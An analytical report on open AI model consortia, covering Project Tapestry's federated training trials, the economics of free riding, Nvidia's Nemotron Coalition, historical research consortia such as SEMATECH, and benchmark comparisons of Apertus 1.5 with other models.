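Project Tapestry completed its first joint runs, which it calls Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026, and the AI Alliance published a report on them nine days later. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, four sites in three countries trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. BharatGen, a government-backed AI programme in India, and Monash University in Australia took part, along with sites in Sydney and Virginia. The AI Alliance noted that companies already train across data centres. Tapestry extends this to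 institutions with no common employer, jurisdiction or hardware.

When the team halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Alliance's summary doesn't include the measure used or the size of the models, so it's unclear whether the model was slightly worse or useless. The figure also can't be compared with Prime Intellect's 20 per cent, which measured extra compute.

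Still, this effect is much larger than one would expect from the best DiLoCo tests. One plausible explanation is that an Indian and an Australian institution probably hold quite different text, which would make their models diverge faster. The runs may also have included very few merges, and going from four merges to two does more harm than going from 6,000 to 3,000.

Unequal machines also caused problems. The Indian site had more GPU and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. If two sites have the same amount of text, and one needs ten hours to train on it while the other needs thirty, the slow site will have done only a third of its work when the fast one finishes. The fast site won't benefit from the rest unless it waits or trains again.

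When one site disconnected, the other kept training with the last update it had received. Neither site waited for the other beyond a set limit. That limit probably contributed to the trouble with unequal machines, because moving on without a slow partner's update keeps a site's chips busy but means it benefits less from that partner's training. A longer limit would improve the exchange but leave chips idle for longer.

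### Survey answers and behaviour

Tapestry's organisers also want members to be able to adapt the shared model to their own cultures. In Milestone Zero, further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A model could therefore match most Egyptians' survey answers about family duty and still give the same advice as before to someone who asked about an ageing parent.

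*Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), by a Tapestry contributor, describes what is probably an early version of this test. It used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. One copy was trained further on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and another on Arabic articles about weather, sport and mathematics. Both then answered ten questions adapted from the World Values Survey, and the contributor compared their answers with Egypt's position on a published map of national values.

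Across four selections of articles, training on the value-laden text moved the answers 0.051 points closer to Egypt than training on the neutral text did, on a scale from −1 to 1. That was three times the spread between selections, so the effect was probably real. The test still failed, because the total movement towards Egypt was 0.039, below the pass mark of 0.05 that the contributor had set in advance.

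The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The contributor had the model write responses to everyday situations, and a program judged which of several prepared actions each response most resembled. One run showed no change in behaviour, but a later run, on a version of the model without any post-training, showed a shift of 0.067 towards Egypt. A single run in either direction deserves little weight, because an earlier survey result that seemed strong vanished when the contributor downloaded a fresh set of articles. The contributor also used only one model, and one or two chips at a time. Merging several countries' models could make the problem harder, since averaging them might weaken the differences that members want to keep.

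### What comes after Milestone Zero

For Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026, the project aimed to expand from two nodes to many, work out how often very unequal sites should merge, continue the work on culture, and write data rules that partners could sign. At the end of November, the AI Alliance blog listed no results from this milestone.

The roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026, early use by industry and governments in the first half of 2027, and an attempt at frontier scale from summer 2027 if there is enough compute, data and money. This schedule is ambitious for a project whose first merges involved so few sites. The chip time the Alliance hopes to raise would be far less than a frontier run needs, even if spreading the work over many sites added no overhead.

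The organisers could keep the consortium and change the training method. In June, the AI Alliance described a base model that a central team would develop before the members trained it further. The project may instead begin with an existing open-weight model. Either choice would greatly reduce joint training. Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science adviser, presented federated training as one possible mechanism at a workshop in Paris, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*.

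### Bad updates, mixed chips and credit

A site with a broken chip or badly cleaned text can damage the shared model, and a hostile site can do it deliberately. If the changes from ten sites are simply averaged, a site that multiplies its change by nine has as much influence as the other nine together. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program, therefore rejects changes below a minimum quality and caps each site's influence. SYNNQ, a project listed by EuroHPC, plans to verify that files are genuine, score how well each site's training went, and filter out unusual contributions.

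These checks will catch crude mistakes, but they could also reject the updates the consortium most wants. If one site trains on Malayalam and nine train mostly on English, for example, the Malayalam site's update will look unusual and may not raise the score on an English test. The coordinator could use a Malayalam test instead, but the Malayalam site would probably have to supply it and could then tailor its update to the test. Neither test would catch a hidden fault that appears only in response to a rare phrase. Contracts between known institutions may offer better protection than any filter, since the other members can exclude or sue one that cheats.

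Different makes of chip cause less trouble, because sites that exchange only weights can use whatever hardware and software they like, as long as they agree on the model's design and the file format. Three American national security laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have worked together on a model in this way. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) reported that their training software scaled well on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The laboratories belong to the same government department but still needed a memorandum of understanding before they could share weights, so universities in ten countries should expect to spend a long time on their own agreement.

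Differences in speed are harder to handle. A consortium can ask slow sites to do fewer steps per round and weight each site's changes to the model by the amount of text used to produce them. But a member with 4,000 chips would then have ten times the influence of one with 400, or 91 per cent of the total if they were the only two. Capping each member's influence at 50 per cent would make the two equal, but would waste most of the larger member's extra work. SYNNQ also plans to give late contributions less weight, which is sensible for the model but puts members with slow machines at a disadvantage.

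The same problem arises when members want credit for what they put in. GPU hours are easy to count, but their value depends on the chip, and a site can use thousands of them training on useless text. Counting tokens rewards volume. The fairest measure might be how much worse the model gets without a particular member, but that means repeating part of the training for each one. When two members hold similar text, removing either one alone barely worsens the model, so this measure would give both almost no credit. Tapestry promises data contributors "recognition & contribution accounting", but its page gives no formula.

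### When one host is better

When members can choose, a single host is nearly always better for a final run. It needs no merging and only one team of engineers to maintain the machines. Faults slowed the first Apertus run even on one machine. If ten sites each work properly 95 per cent of the time and their faults are unrelated, all ten will be working at once only about 60 per cent of the time. Milestone Zero's tolerance of disconnections helps, but the model still loses the training that the disconnected sites would have contributed.

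Relying on one host has its own risks. Another user's claim on Alps interrupted the Apertus team's work, and a foreign partner would have had even less say. A host government could also change its priorities halfway through a run. A contract can reduce these risks by guaranteeing machine time and giving each member regular copies of the unfinished model.

Pooling across sites works much better for work other than the final training run. That other work took most of BigScience's computing hours, and much of it doesn't need a fast connection between sites. One member can test small models while another cleans text and a third evaluates the results. In reinforcement learning, some sites can generate the answers used for training while the host updates the model, though the host must periodically send them new weights.

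A consortium with ten million hours could therefore look for one host with three million and seven members with a million each. The host's share would be enough to train a model of roughly 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the other members would run the experiments on their own machines, so no one would need DiLoCo. Those members would have to start several months before the host, which needs their results to settle the design.

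The case for merging is still strongest when members can't move their data off site. Hospitals in different countries may have no other way to train one model on all their records. A hospital that only wants a model suited to its own patients has the simpler option of downloading a finished open model and training it further on its own machines.

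## Why members pay for a model that others can use free

A hospital that downloads a finished open model pays nothing towards making it. A consortium wants people to use its work this way, but it still has to persuade someone to pay, and any company it asks could instead wait and download the model for free, which economists call free riding.

### The choice facing one firm

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and 50 firms could each pay $20 million. The model is worth $60 million to each of them, or $3 billion in total, so they would all be better off if they built it. A firm that pays gains $40 million. But if the other 49 build the model without its money, it can download the model and gain the full $60 million. If every firm reasons like this, nobody builds the model and they all gain nothing.

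It therefore matters how likely a firm's own payment is to decide whether the model exists. The firm does better by paying if

q × W + b > p,

where q is the chance that its payment is decisive, W is what the free version is worth to it, b is what it expects to gain from anything reserved for members, and p is the payment. With no members' benefits, 60q has to exceed 20, so the firm needs more than a one in three chance of being decisive. Among 50 equal contributors, it will rarely believe that. The other 49 would already have $980 million, and the organisers would probably train a slightly smaller model instead of giving up. If the model's value fell in proportion to its budget, a firm that kept its $20 million would lose only $1.2 million.

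Organisers can make every payment decisive by promising to start only if all 50 firms sign, and to refund the money otherwise. Each firm then chooses between gaining $40 million and gaining nothing. But any firm can hold out for a discount, and few people would expect the organisers to cancel a billion-dollar project over the last $20 million.

A lower threshold is more believable but gives firms less reason to pay. Suppose the project needs 40 firms to pay $25 million each. If each of the other 49 firms has an 80 per cent chance of paying, there is only a 14 per cent chance that exactly 39 of them pay, which is the only case where the last firm's payment decides whether the project goes ahead. That firm would be spending $25 million for an average benefit of $8.4 million. Even with a refund if too few firms sign, it could expect to gain about $21 million by signing and $28 million by staying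 out. Project Tapestry's conditions for attempting frontier scale are a looser threshold of this kind.

Early access gives firms a reason to pay even when they don't expect to be decisive. If members get the model six months before everyone else, and outsiders lose a quarter of its value by waiting, then b is $15 million and W falls to $45 million. A firm now needs only a one in nine chance of being decisive. But the model isn't open during those six months, which is a long time in AI.

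A say in the model's design also counts towards b. A carmaker that needs a model small enough to run in a vehicle might value choosing the model's size more than getting early access. But 50 members can't all get the model they want, so this benefit is worth most to the few with the most influence.

A government could also match each payment, which would halve the firm's cost to $10 million. The firm would still be better off staying out if it expected the others to pay, but combining matching with early access would make paying the better choice whatever the others did.

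| Terms | Gain from paying ($ million) | Gain from staying out if the model still appears ($ million) | Chance of being decisive that justifies paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 40 | 60 | Above 33% |
| Six months' early access | 40 | 45 | Above 11% |
| Government matches each payment | 50 | 60 | Above 17% |
| Early access and matching | 50 | 45 | Any |

All these calculations assume that firms have no good free alternative. If another company already gives away a model worth $45 million to a firm, the consortium's model adds only $15 million in value, and the firm shouldn't pay $20 million for it even if its payment is certain to be decisive. A consortium therefore finds it hardest to raise money when companies are releasing good open models.

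Governments are in a better position than firms, because they can tax the people who benefit. Switzerland can't tax the Austrians who download Apertus. But it could be fairly confident that nobody else would build a model to Swiss requirements, so q was probably close to one for the Swiss universities.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, 2026) that companies will eventually solve this problem because they will have to. He predicted that a group of companies would jointly fund a set of open models for use across industry, and called this the only stable long-term way to pay for open models near the frontier.

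Lambert expects the cost of training models that matter to rise from millions of dollars to billions. A company that has spent billions can earn more by selling its best model than by giving it away. He therefore expects more companies to release small open models, which customers can adapt to narrow tasks, but fewer to release their strongest ones. He points to Meta's shift away from its Llama models and to prominent departures from Ai2 and from Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba. He also doubts that the Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep paying for larger models while giving them away.

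More businesses are coming to depend on open models. Lambert thinks that as the supply of these models shrinks, many businesses would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. In return, they might influence decisions such as the model's size, or get the model early enough to build tools for it. Demand would rise further if companies stopped selling access to their best models. Lambert's example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was not on general sale at the time.

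A tenth of the cost of a $1 billion model is $100 million, which is more than the model is worth to any firm in the example above. A fiftieth, or $20 million, is affordable, but a firm paying so little will probably assume that the project can manage without it. Lambert makes a good case that many companies will want a consortium, but each could still wait for the others to pay. His most persuasive point is that free alternatives will become scarce, because that would make the consortium's model worth more to each firm.

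Lambert himself is wary of the idea. His instinct was that it would fail, because training a good model takes intense focus and close integration of every part of the work. A company can concentrate on its own needs, whereas a consortium has to serve many kinds of user. He thought economic pressure would eventually overcome these problems. He may be right, but that pressure would not make a consortium better at training models.

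### The Nemotron Coalition

Free riding is much less of a problem if one party gains enough to pay the whole bill. Lambert saw Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as an attempt to start a consortium with one wealthy company's money. NVIDIA (2026) announced the coalition on 16 March with eight other members. Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI are developing its first project, a base model, and the other members are to help with post-training. The model will form the basis of Nemotron 4, the next generation of Nvidia's open models.

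| Member | Known for | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Joint development of the base model |
| Black Forest Labs | Image models | Skills in combining text, images and video |
| Cursor | A code editor with built-in AI | Test data and performance requirements |
| LangChain | Software for building AI agents | Reliable use of tools and work on long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in developing models |
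| Reflection AI | Open language models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Language and voice expertise |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A service for adapting models | Data |

Training takes place on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud computing service. No other member announced a cash payment, and Nvidia wrote only that they "may contribute" data, tests, research and experts. It also included a legal notice that its statements about future products were not a commitment. The members can keep developing their own models, some of which compete with Nemotron.

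Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that most organisations couldn't afford the investment alone. Four more companies joined in June. One of them, the South Korean firm NAVER Cloud (2026), wrote that a strong model needs data, stable training, rigorous testing and practical knowledge all at once, which is becoming difficult for a single company. Another, the French AI agent developer H Company, thought it essential for European companies to take part in the international groups building AI. The other two were Prime Intellect and Nous Research, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*.

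Prime Intellect's contribution shows why a small company might join. It offered more than 2,500 environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and promised to release everything it contributes under open licences. It also sells a service that lets customers train Nemotron models further on their own data (Prime Intellect, 2026), so a better Nemotron could bring it more customers. It had already built much of what it offered, so contributing cost it far less than a share of the training bill would have.

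Nvidia has released several models since March, but none yet from the Nemotron 4 family. Nemotron 3 Ultra came out in June with about 550 billion parameters. It was the largest recent open-weight release from the United States, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning followed in August. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) introduced two more, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt. Nvidia lists weights, data, training recipes and tests for the Nemotron 3 family on its open-source site, so those models come close to the definition of fully open.

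The coalition's own model is taking longer. Employees told The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 would have at least a trillion parameters and might be ready by late autumn, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, would arrive in early 2027. It credited the coalition, which now includes cybersecurity firms, with contributing data and expertise to the model. It is hard to tell how much the partners have helped, because Nvidia was already releasing Nemotron models without them.

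### Why a chip seller gives models away

Nvidia can profit from a free model because people need chips to run it. If open models led customers to buy an extra $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and half of that was profit, the company would recover the cost of a $1 billion model without needing anyone else to pay. Rival chipmakers would benefit too, because Nemotron's weights can run on their hardware, but Nvidia can make sure the models run especially well on its own.

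Nvidia also has a longer-term reason to want many companies building AI. A few large developers could design their own chips, as Google does, and could use their size to bargain over Nvidia's prices. Thousands of smaller firms adapting open models are safer customers. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, described Nemotron's first job as enabling Nvidia to "continue to exist as a company", Turing Post reported. Briski gave Reuters a broader explanation, saying that every company and country needs open frontier models for safety, security and innovation, and as a foundation that lasts from one generation to the next. The two explanations are compatible, since a country that builds its services on Nemotron will probably buy many Nvidia chips.

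The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, based on a regulatory filing and executives' interviews with Wired. But according to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the filings describe that sum as multi-year cloud agreements for research and for DGX Cloud. This second source is weaker, but the distinction is plausible. If so, the $26 billion is a ceiling on computing for several purposes, and open models are only one of them.

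Nvidia would have reason to stop funding free models once they no longer brought in enough extra profit. Lambert suggested three ways this could happen. Nemotron could become so good that it took business from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. Those companies could instead develop their own chips, leaving Nvidia without the spare cash to fund free models. Or Nvidia's researchers could do so well that the company decided to keep its best model private and use its own chips to pursue superintelligence. In the first and third cases, Nvidia would withdraw because Nemotron had succeeded, so good results don't guarantee future funding.

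When Meta turned away from Llama, nobody lost the copies they had, but companies that had built products on Llama could no longer count on Meta for a successor. If Nvidia did the same, its users would be a little better off because they would also have training data and recipes, but they would still need someone to pay for the next training run. If 50 members split a $1 billion cost equally and one leaves, the other 49 can cover the gap by paying $20.4 million each instead of $20 million, whereas users who lose a sole sponsor have to find the full $1 billion.

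### What dues buy at the AI Alliance

The AI Alliance spreads the cost of its advocacy over many members through its trade association. The association sells four levels of membership, according to the AI Alliance membership page. Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers policy work, while Gold members can vote for that committee. Both can lead working groups and receive project support. Silver members, companies with more than 100 people, get only basic benefits, such as joining working groups, attending events and having their logo displayed. Start-ups and small firms have their own level with similar benefits.

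This pricing is a sensible response to free riding. If the association persuades Congress not to restrict open models, every company that uses them will benefit, including those that paid nothing, but the association can reserve committee seats and publicity for its members. A Platinum member's fee buys influence over what the association tells Congress. It doesn't buy a vote on the size of a model or the text used to train it, because partners join Project Tapestry separately.

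A member of the Alliance can keep control of a project and receive some assistance, or the Alliance can govern the project and help with computing, fundraising, legal work and security. A company that contributes important software may prefer to keep control, but depending on that software would then be risky for other firms because the company could change direction. Alliance control reduces that risk but probably slows decisions.

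Nvidia's coalition has a simpler structure than the Alliance. The launch announcement mentioned no dues, board or voting rules, and Nvidia, which owns the machines, presumably makes the final decisions. This structure may be why the coalition can train large models, but it also means that a member who disagrees with Nvidia can do little except leave.

Joining either group places few demands on a company's own strategy. The AI Alliance still lists Meta as a member even though Meta has turned away from Llama, so a long membership list is weak evidence of how many open models the members will fund.

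### SEMATECH

Nobody has yet studied the effects of AI consortia over many years, but older industries provide some evidence. SEMATECH, an American consortium for improving chip manufacturing, is a useful case because its rules combined several of the remedies for free riding. Fourteen semiconductor companies founded it in 1987, when Japanese competitors were gaining market share. The Department of Defense paid nearly half of the consortium's annual budget of about $200 million.

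According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), Sematech's members owed 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum stopped firms from paying almost nothing to learn from everyone else, but it was hard on small companies. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, while the maximum would have lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent for a firm with sales of $3 billion. Members also had to give two years' notice, so a firm couldn't leave as soon as it had learned something useful.

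At first, SEMATECH barred equipment makers from selling outsiders any machines developed with its help for a year. It also reserved its knowledge for members for two years. Outsiders and the equipment makers objected strongly, and the consortium dropped both rules. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH therefore had both matching funds and early access, the combination that makes paying worthwhile in the example above.

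Even so, three members had left by early 1993. They complained that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment companies. Spending on projects with those companies had grown from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. Better equipment eventually helped everyone who bought it, so the members were paying for something less exclusive than before. But Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million.

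Irwin and Klenow tested whether the consortium made its members do more research or let them avoid repeating each other's work. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each firm's usual spending, its age and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership reduced research spending by between 1 and 1.8 per cent of sales, or roughly $300 million a year across all members. Research spending here includes the members' payments to SEMATECH, which came to about $100 million, so they must have cut their own research by around $400 million.

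Irwin and Klenow concluded that the members had mostly saved money by sharing work. If so, they had a good private reason to pay and didn't clearly need a subsidy. An AI company might likewise join a consortium to save money by no longer training its own general-purpose model. In that case the consortium would produce an open model, but total research could fall.

The sample behind the estimate included only six of the 14 founders, and firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from outsiders in ways that the accounts don't show. The method also can't detect an effect that SEMATECH had on the whole industry. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes the reduction as small and only marginally significant. The journal article gives somewhat stronger evidence, because most of its estimates are well beyond what chance would explain. But its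 productivity results were too imprecise to show whether SEMATECH made its members better at producing chips.

### Japanese research consortia

Japan provides a larger sample. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 of the company consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. For each one, they counted the patents that members filed in the relevant technologies before, during and after the project, and compared the members with other companies that did a lot of research.

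In the strictest comparison, joining a consortium raised a firm's patenting by only about 5 per cent. Simpler methods gave a much larger estimate, but they did less to allow for strong research companies being more likely to take part. Results varied widely between consortia. Consortia did best when their members already worked on similar technologies, measured by the fields in which each pair of firms held patents. They also did better when they concentrated on basic research. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when their members sold competing products.

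Budget size had little measurable effect. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggested that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, but acknowledged that poor spending data could also explain the result. They knew each project's total budget but not how members had divided it, and some firms ran parallel research that outsiders could not see.

The timing of the patents is perhaps the most useful warning for AI. Many of the consortia had to own any patents that came directly from their work. Members' advantage in patenting shrank in roughly the fourth to eighth years, when many projects were ending, and then grew strongly. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that firms had held back useful discoveries until they could patent them alone. A member of an AI consortium could similarly contribute its second-best data or keep a new training method for its own product, and the consortium would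 have trouble proving it.

On these findings, the Nemotron Coalition looks fairly well designed. Its members all work with similar technology, but many sell different things. An image-generation company and a code-editor company pose little competitive threat to each other. Mistral and Reflection AI both develop general-purpose models, so they have more reason to hold back.

Members of SEMATECH, the American consortium, cut their research spending, whereas *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that participating firms often spent more on research and were also more productive. One possible reason for the difference is that knowledge from a Japanese consortium made further work in the same area more worthwhile, while SEMATECH replaced work that its members would otherwise have done themselves. Either could happen in AI. An open base model might lead a company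 to close its own pretraining team, or to hire more people to adapt the model.

We can't infer much from either case about how many firms would pay for something that anyone can download on the same day. SEMATECH's members had early access to equipment, and much of what they learned passed from person to person. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between six months and two and a half years. Several executives told government auditors that these loans were the easiest way to spread the technology. An open AI consortium could also borrow staff from its members, without delaying its model's release. Anyone could download the weights, but only the members would have engineers who had spent a year helping to train them. Smaller firms would struggle to take part, as they did at SEMATECH, because they can't spare their best people for so long.

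### What rivals may share

Competition law limits how far members can cooperate. The United States relaxed its rules for joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, three years before SEMATECH began. Under the Act, courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A venture that notifies the authorities also faces lower damages if it loses a case. European Union rules exempt many joint research agreements, but generally not those between competitors that together hold more than a quarter of the relevant market.

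Rivals can usually share the work on a joint model, including its code, training data, test results and costs. They should not use project meetings to discuss what they charge customers or to divide up markets. Promising each other to stop training their own models would also be risky. SEMATECH left its members free to do any research they liked elsewhere. Each could decide alone to spend less on that research, but an agreement among them to do so would have been much harder to defend.

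## How good the resulting models are

Some of the most detailed evidence on how good joint models are comes from Apertus 1.5, which the Swiss AI Initiative released in October 2026 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Xu and colleagues, who built it, ran roughly 50 text tests and 70 image tests, and used the same software to test many of its rivals.

A developer's tests of its own model deserve some caution. The team used 37 of the text tests to guide its work and set six others aside. During post-training, the 8B model's average rose by 7.7 points on the first group and 3.5 on the second. The 70B model's rose by 9.0 and 3.2. Some tests leave more room for improvement than others, which may explain some of the gap, but part of the gain on the first group probably came from tuning the models to those tests.

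### Against models of similar size

The table gives scores in per cent, with every model answering directly instead of writing out its reasoning first. Apertus, EuroLLM and Ai2's Olmo 3 are fully open, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is open-weight. EuroLLM is a separate project from OpenEuroLLM.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Olmo 3 7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions | 70.5 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
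| IFEval: following exact instructions | 87.1 | 82.8 | 66.0 | 84.3 |
| MATH-500: competition problems | 51.2 | 77.2 | 35.4 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval: short programs | 68.8 | 81.6 | 38.8 | 88.3 |
| Global-MMLU: exam questions in many languages | 59.4 | 46.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 |
| SwitzerlandQA: questions about Switzerland | 64.6 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 67.9 |

Apertus does best at following instructions. It beat every model of its size, including the open-weight ones, on all three tests of whether an answer meets exact requirements, such as a word limit. Xu and colleagues also describe it as the leader in knowledge among fully open models of its class, which is true on MMLU but not on a harder version of the test, where Olmo scored 52.7 and Apertus 48.8. Olmo was far ahead of Apertus in maths and programming, and Qwen was even further ahead.

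The results on images are similar. On DocVQA, a test of answering questions about scanned documents, the 8B Apertus scored 84.8, compared with 69.1 for Ai2's Molmo2 and 95.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. An office that used Apertus to read invoices might have to correct about three times as many mistakes as with Qwen.

The 70B Apertus is a much weaker argument for pooling chips. It scored 6 points higher than the 8B on MMLU and wrote better programs, but it did slightly worse on DocVQA (82.6) and about 10 points worse on one test of instruction following. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the 70B adds little on most image tests. However, it had half as much additional pretraining as the 8B, and 180 steps of reinforcement learning rather than 480. A fairer test would train both models equally.

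The 70B also scored 0.66 per cent on a set of 911 very hard texts to translate, against 1.32 per cent for the 8B. That is about 6 correct translations against 12, too few to show that the smaller model translates better.

### Romansh and other public aims

The Swiss universities have clearly succeeded with Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has too few speakers to interest most companies. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, one of its written varieties, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. The universities' Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 77.1, up from 51.8 for its predecessor, while EuroLLM 22B received 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B received 0. The raters came from the Apertus team and its contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain such large differences. Google's much larger Gemma 4 31B was not in this comparison, but on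 an automatic measure it scored 45.5, well below Apertus at 62.2.

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to post-training aimed at Romansh, so it did not need a larger model. Translation into Swiss German is still poor. Raters gave Apertus 34.2 for the Bernese dialect and 28.3 for the St. Gallen dialect, although EuroLLM scored only about half as high. EuroLLM was clearly better than Apertus at Dutch.

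The new Apertus 8B did worse than the first in some other languages. Its automatic score for translation into Serbian in Cyrillic was 8.2, down from 54.9. The score is based on matching characters, so the model may simply have answered in the Latin alphabet, which Serbs also use. A public office in Belgrade would still need to check whether that explains the drop.

Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. Apertus 1.5 8B made about 44 errors per 100 words of Polish, about two thirds as many as the best of three specialised audio models. In English it made about 15, while the best of the three made 4.

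The advantage in smaller languages is narrower than the summary in the technical report suggests. Xu and colleagues report that a 13-point gap to Qwen3.5 9B on English knowledge tests shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural ones. That is the median across the 12 tests they report, but the average is about six points because Qwen led by 15 on Global-MMLU and by 27 on a multilingual logic test. Gemma 4 31B scored 77.8 on questions about Switzerland, 8 points more than the 70B Apertus, so a large company can evidently collect many facts about a small country without setting out to serve it.

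### Consortium models on an independent index

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single score. Most of the tests measure long practical tasks, such as software repair, office work and scientific analysis. Its November 2026 scores for leading models are below, with consortium and institute models added for comparison. All the models except Claude are open-weight or fully open.

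| Model | Maker | Kind of maker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Company | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Company | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Company | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Company | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Company | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Company | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Company | 20 |
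| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | Institute | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Company | 14 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Ai2 | Institute | None |
| Marin | Stanford University, with outside contributors | Institute | None |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Consortium | None |
| OpenEuroLLM | European universities, companies and computing centres | Consortium | None |

No consortium model has a score. Artificial Analysis notes that the first Apertus 70B has no public API, and its page on Olmo 3.1 has the same note. Marin and OpenEuroLLM are missing from the November comparison altogether. This absence is a practical disadvantage in itself, because a firm choosing a model from such a list would never come across Apertus.

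Other results still give a rough idea of where they would stand. Qwen3.5 27B, an earlier model than the one in the table, has well under half the parameters of the 70B Apertus but beat it on 17 of the 19 main text tests that Xu and colleagues ran, so Apertus would probably score below 20. Design for Online's *AllenAI* lists Olmo 3.1 32B Think at 13.9 on an earlier version of the index. At about that time, the best Claude model scored 61.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.5, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Both websites copied their scores from Artificial Analysis, possibly from different versions of the index, so the comparison is rough at best.

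The scores are also not proportional to usefulness. Willison reported in August, in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52, one point below models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. On the November version the same model scored 20, 12 points below the newest GLM. Its score fell because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests, which may separate large models from small ones more clearly.

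Nvidia's score is surprisingly low for a company with so many chips. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is fairly small, with 120 billion parameters, and its low price and high speed may matter more to Nvidia's customers than its score. But three members of Nvidia's coalition, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral and Reflection AI, have released models that scored higher. The partners have the skill to improve Nemotron 4, if they are willing to share their best work.

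K2 Horizon, from an Abu Dhabi university's Institute of Foundation Models, is the most encouraging result for anyone outside the large companies. It scored four points higher than Nvidia's model. The smallest version, with 3.7 billion parameters, is one of the two highest-scoring models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, according to Artificial Analysis. The institute is a single organization, though, so it doesn't need dozens of members to agree.

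The index leaves out much of what consortia are trying to achieve. Artificial Analysis tests multilingual ability separately and does not count it in the main score, so a model's skill in Romansh does not raise that score. On the company's openness index, Apertus 70B and two Olmo models share the highest score, 89 out of 100, while some OpenAI models receive 6.

### How far open models trail closed ones

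Headlines about open models being only a few months behind closed ones refer to the best open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Chinese laboratories had made all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its study of 2023 to October 2025. It measures ability with an index that combines nearly 40 tests into one scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model, found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better, and counted the days since.

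The estimated lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random selections of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If it had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

Even with a stricter definition, the results depend on the choice of tests. Developers can practise on public tests but cannot see the questions on private ones, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models seem to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

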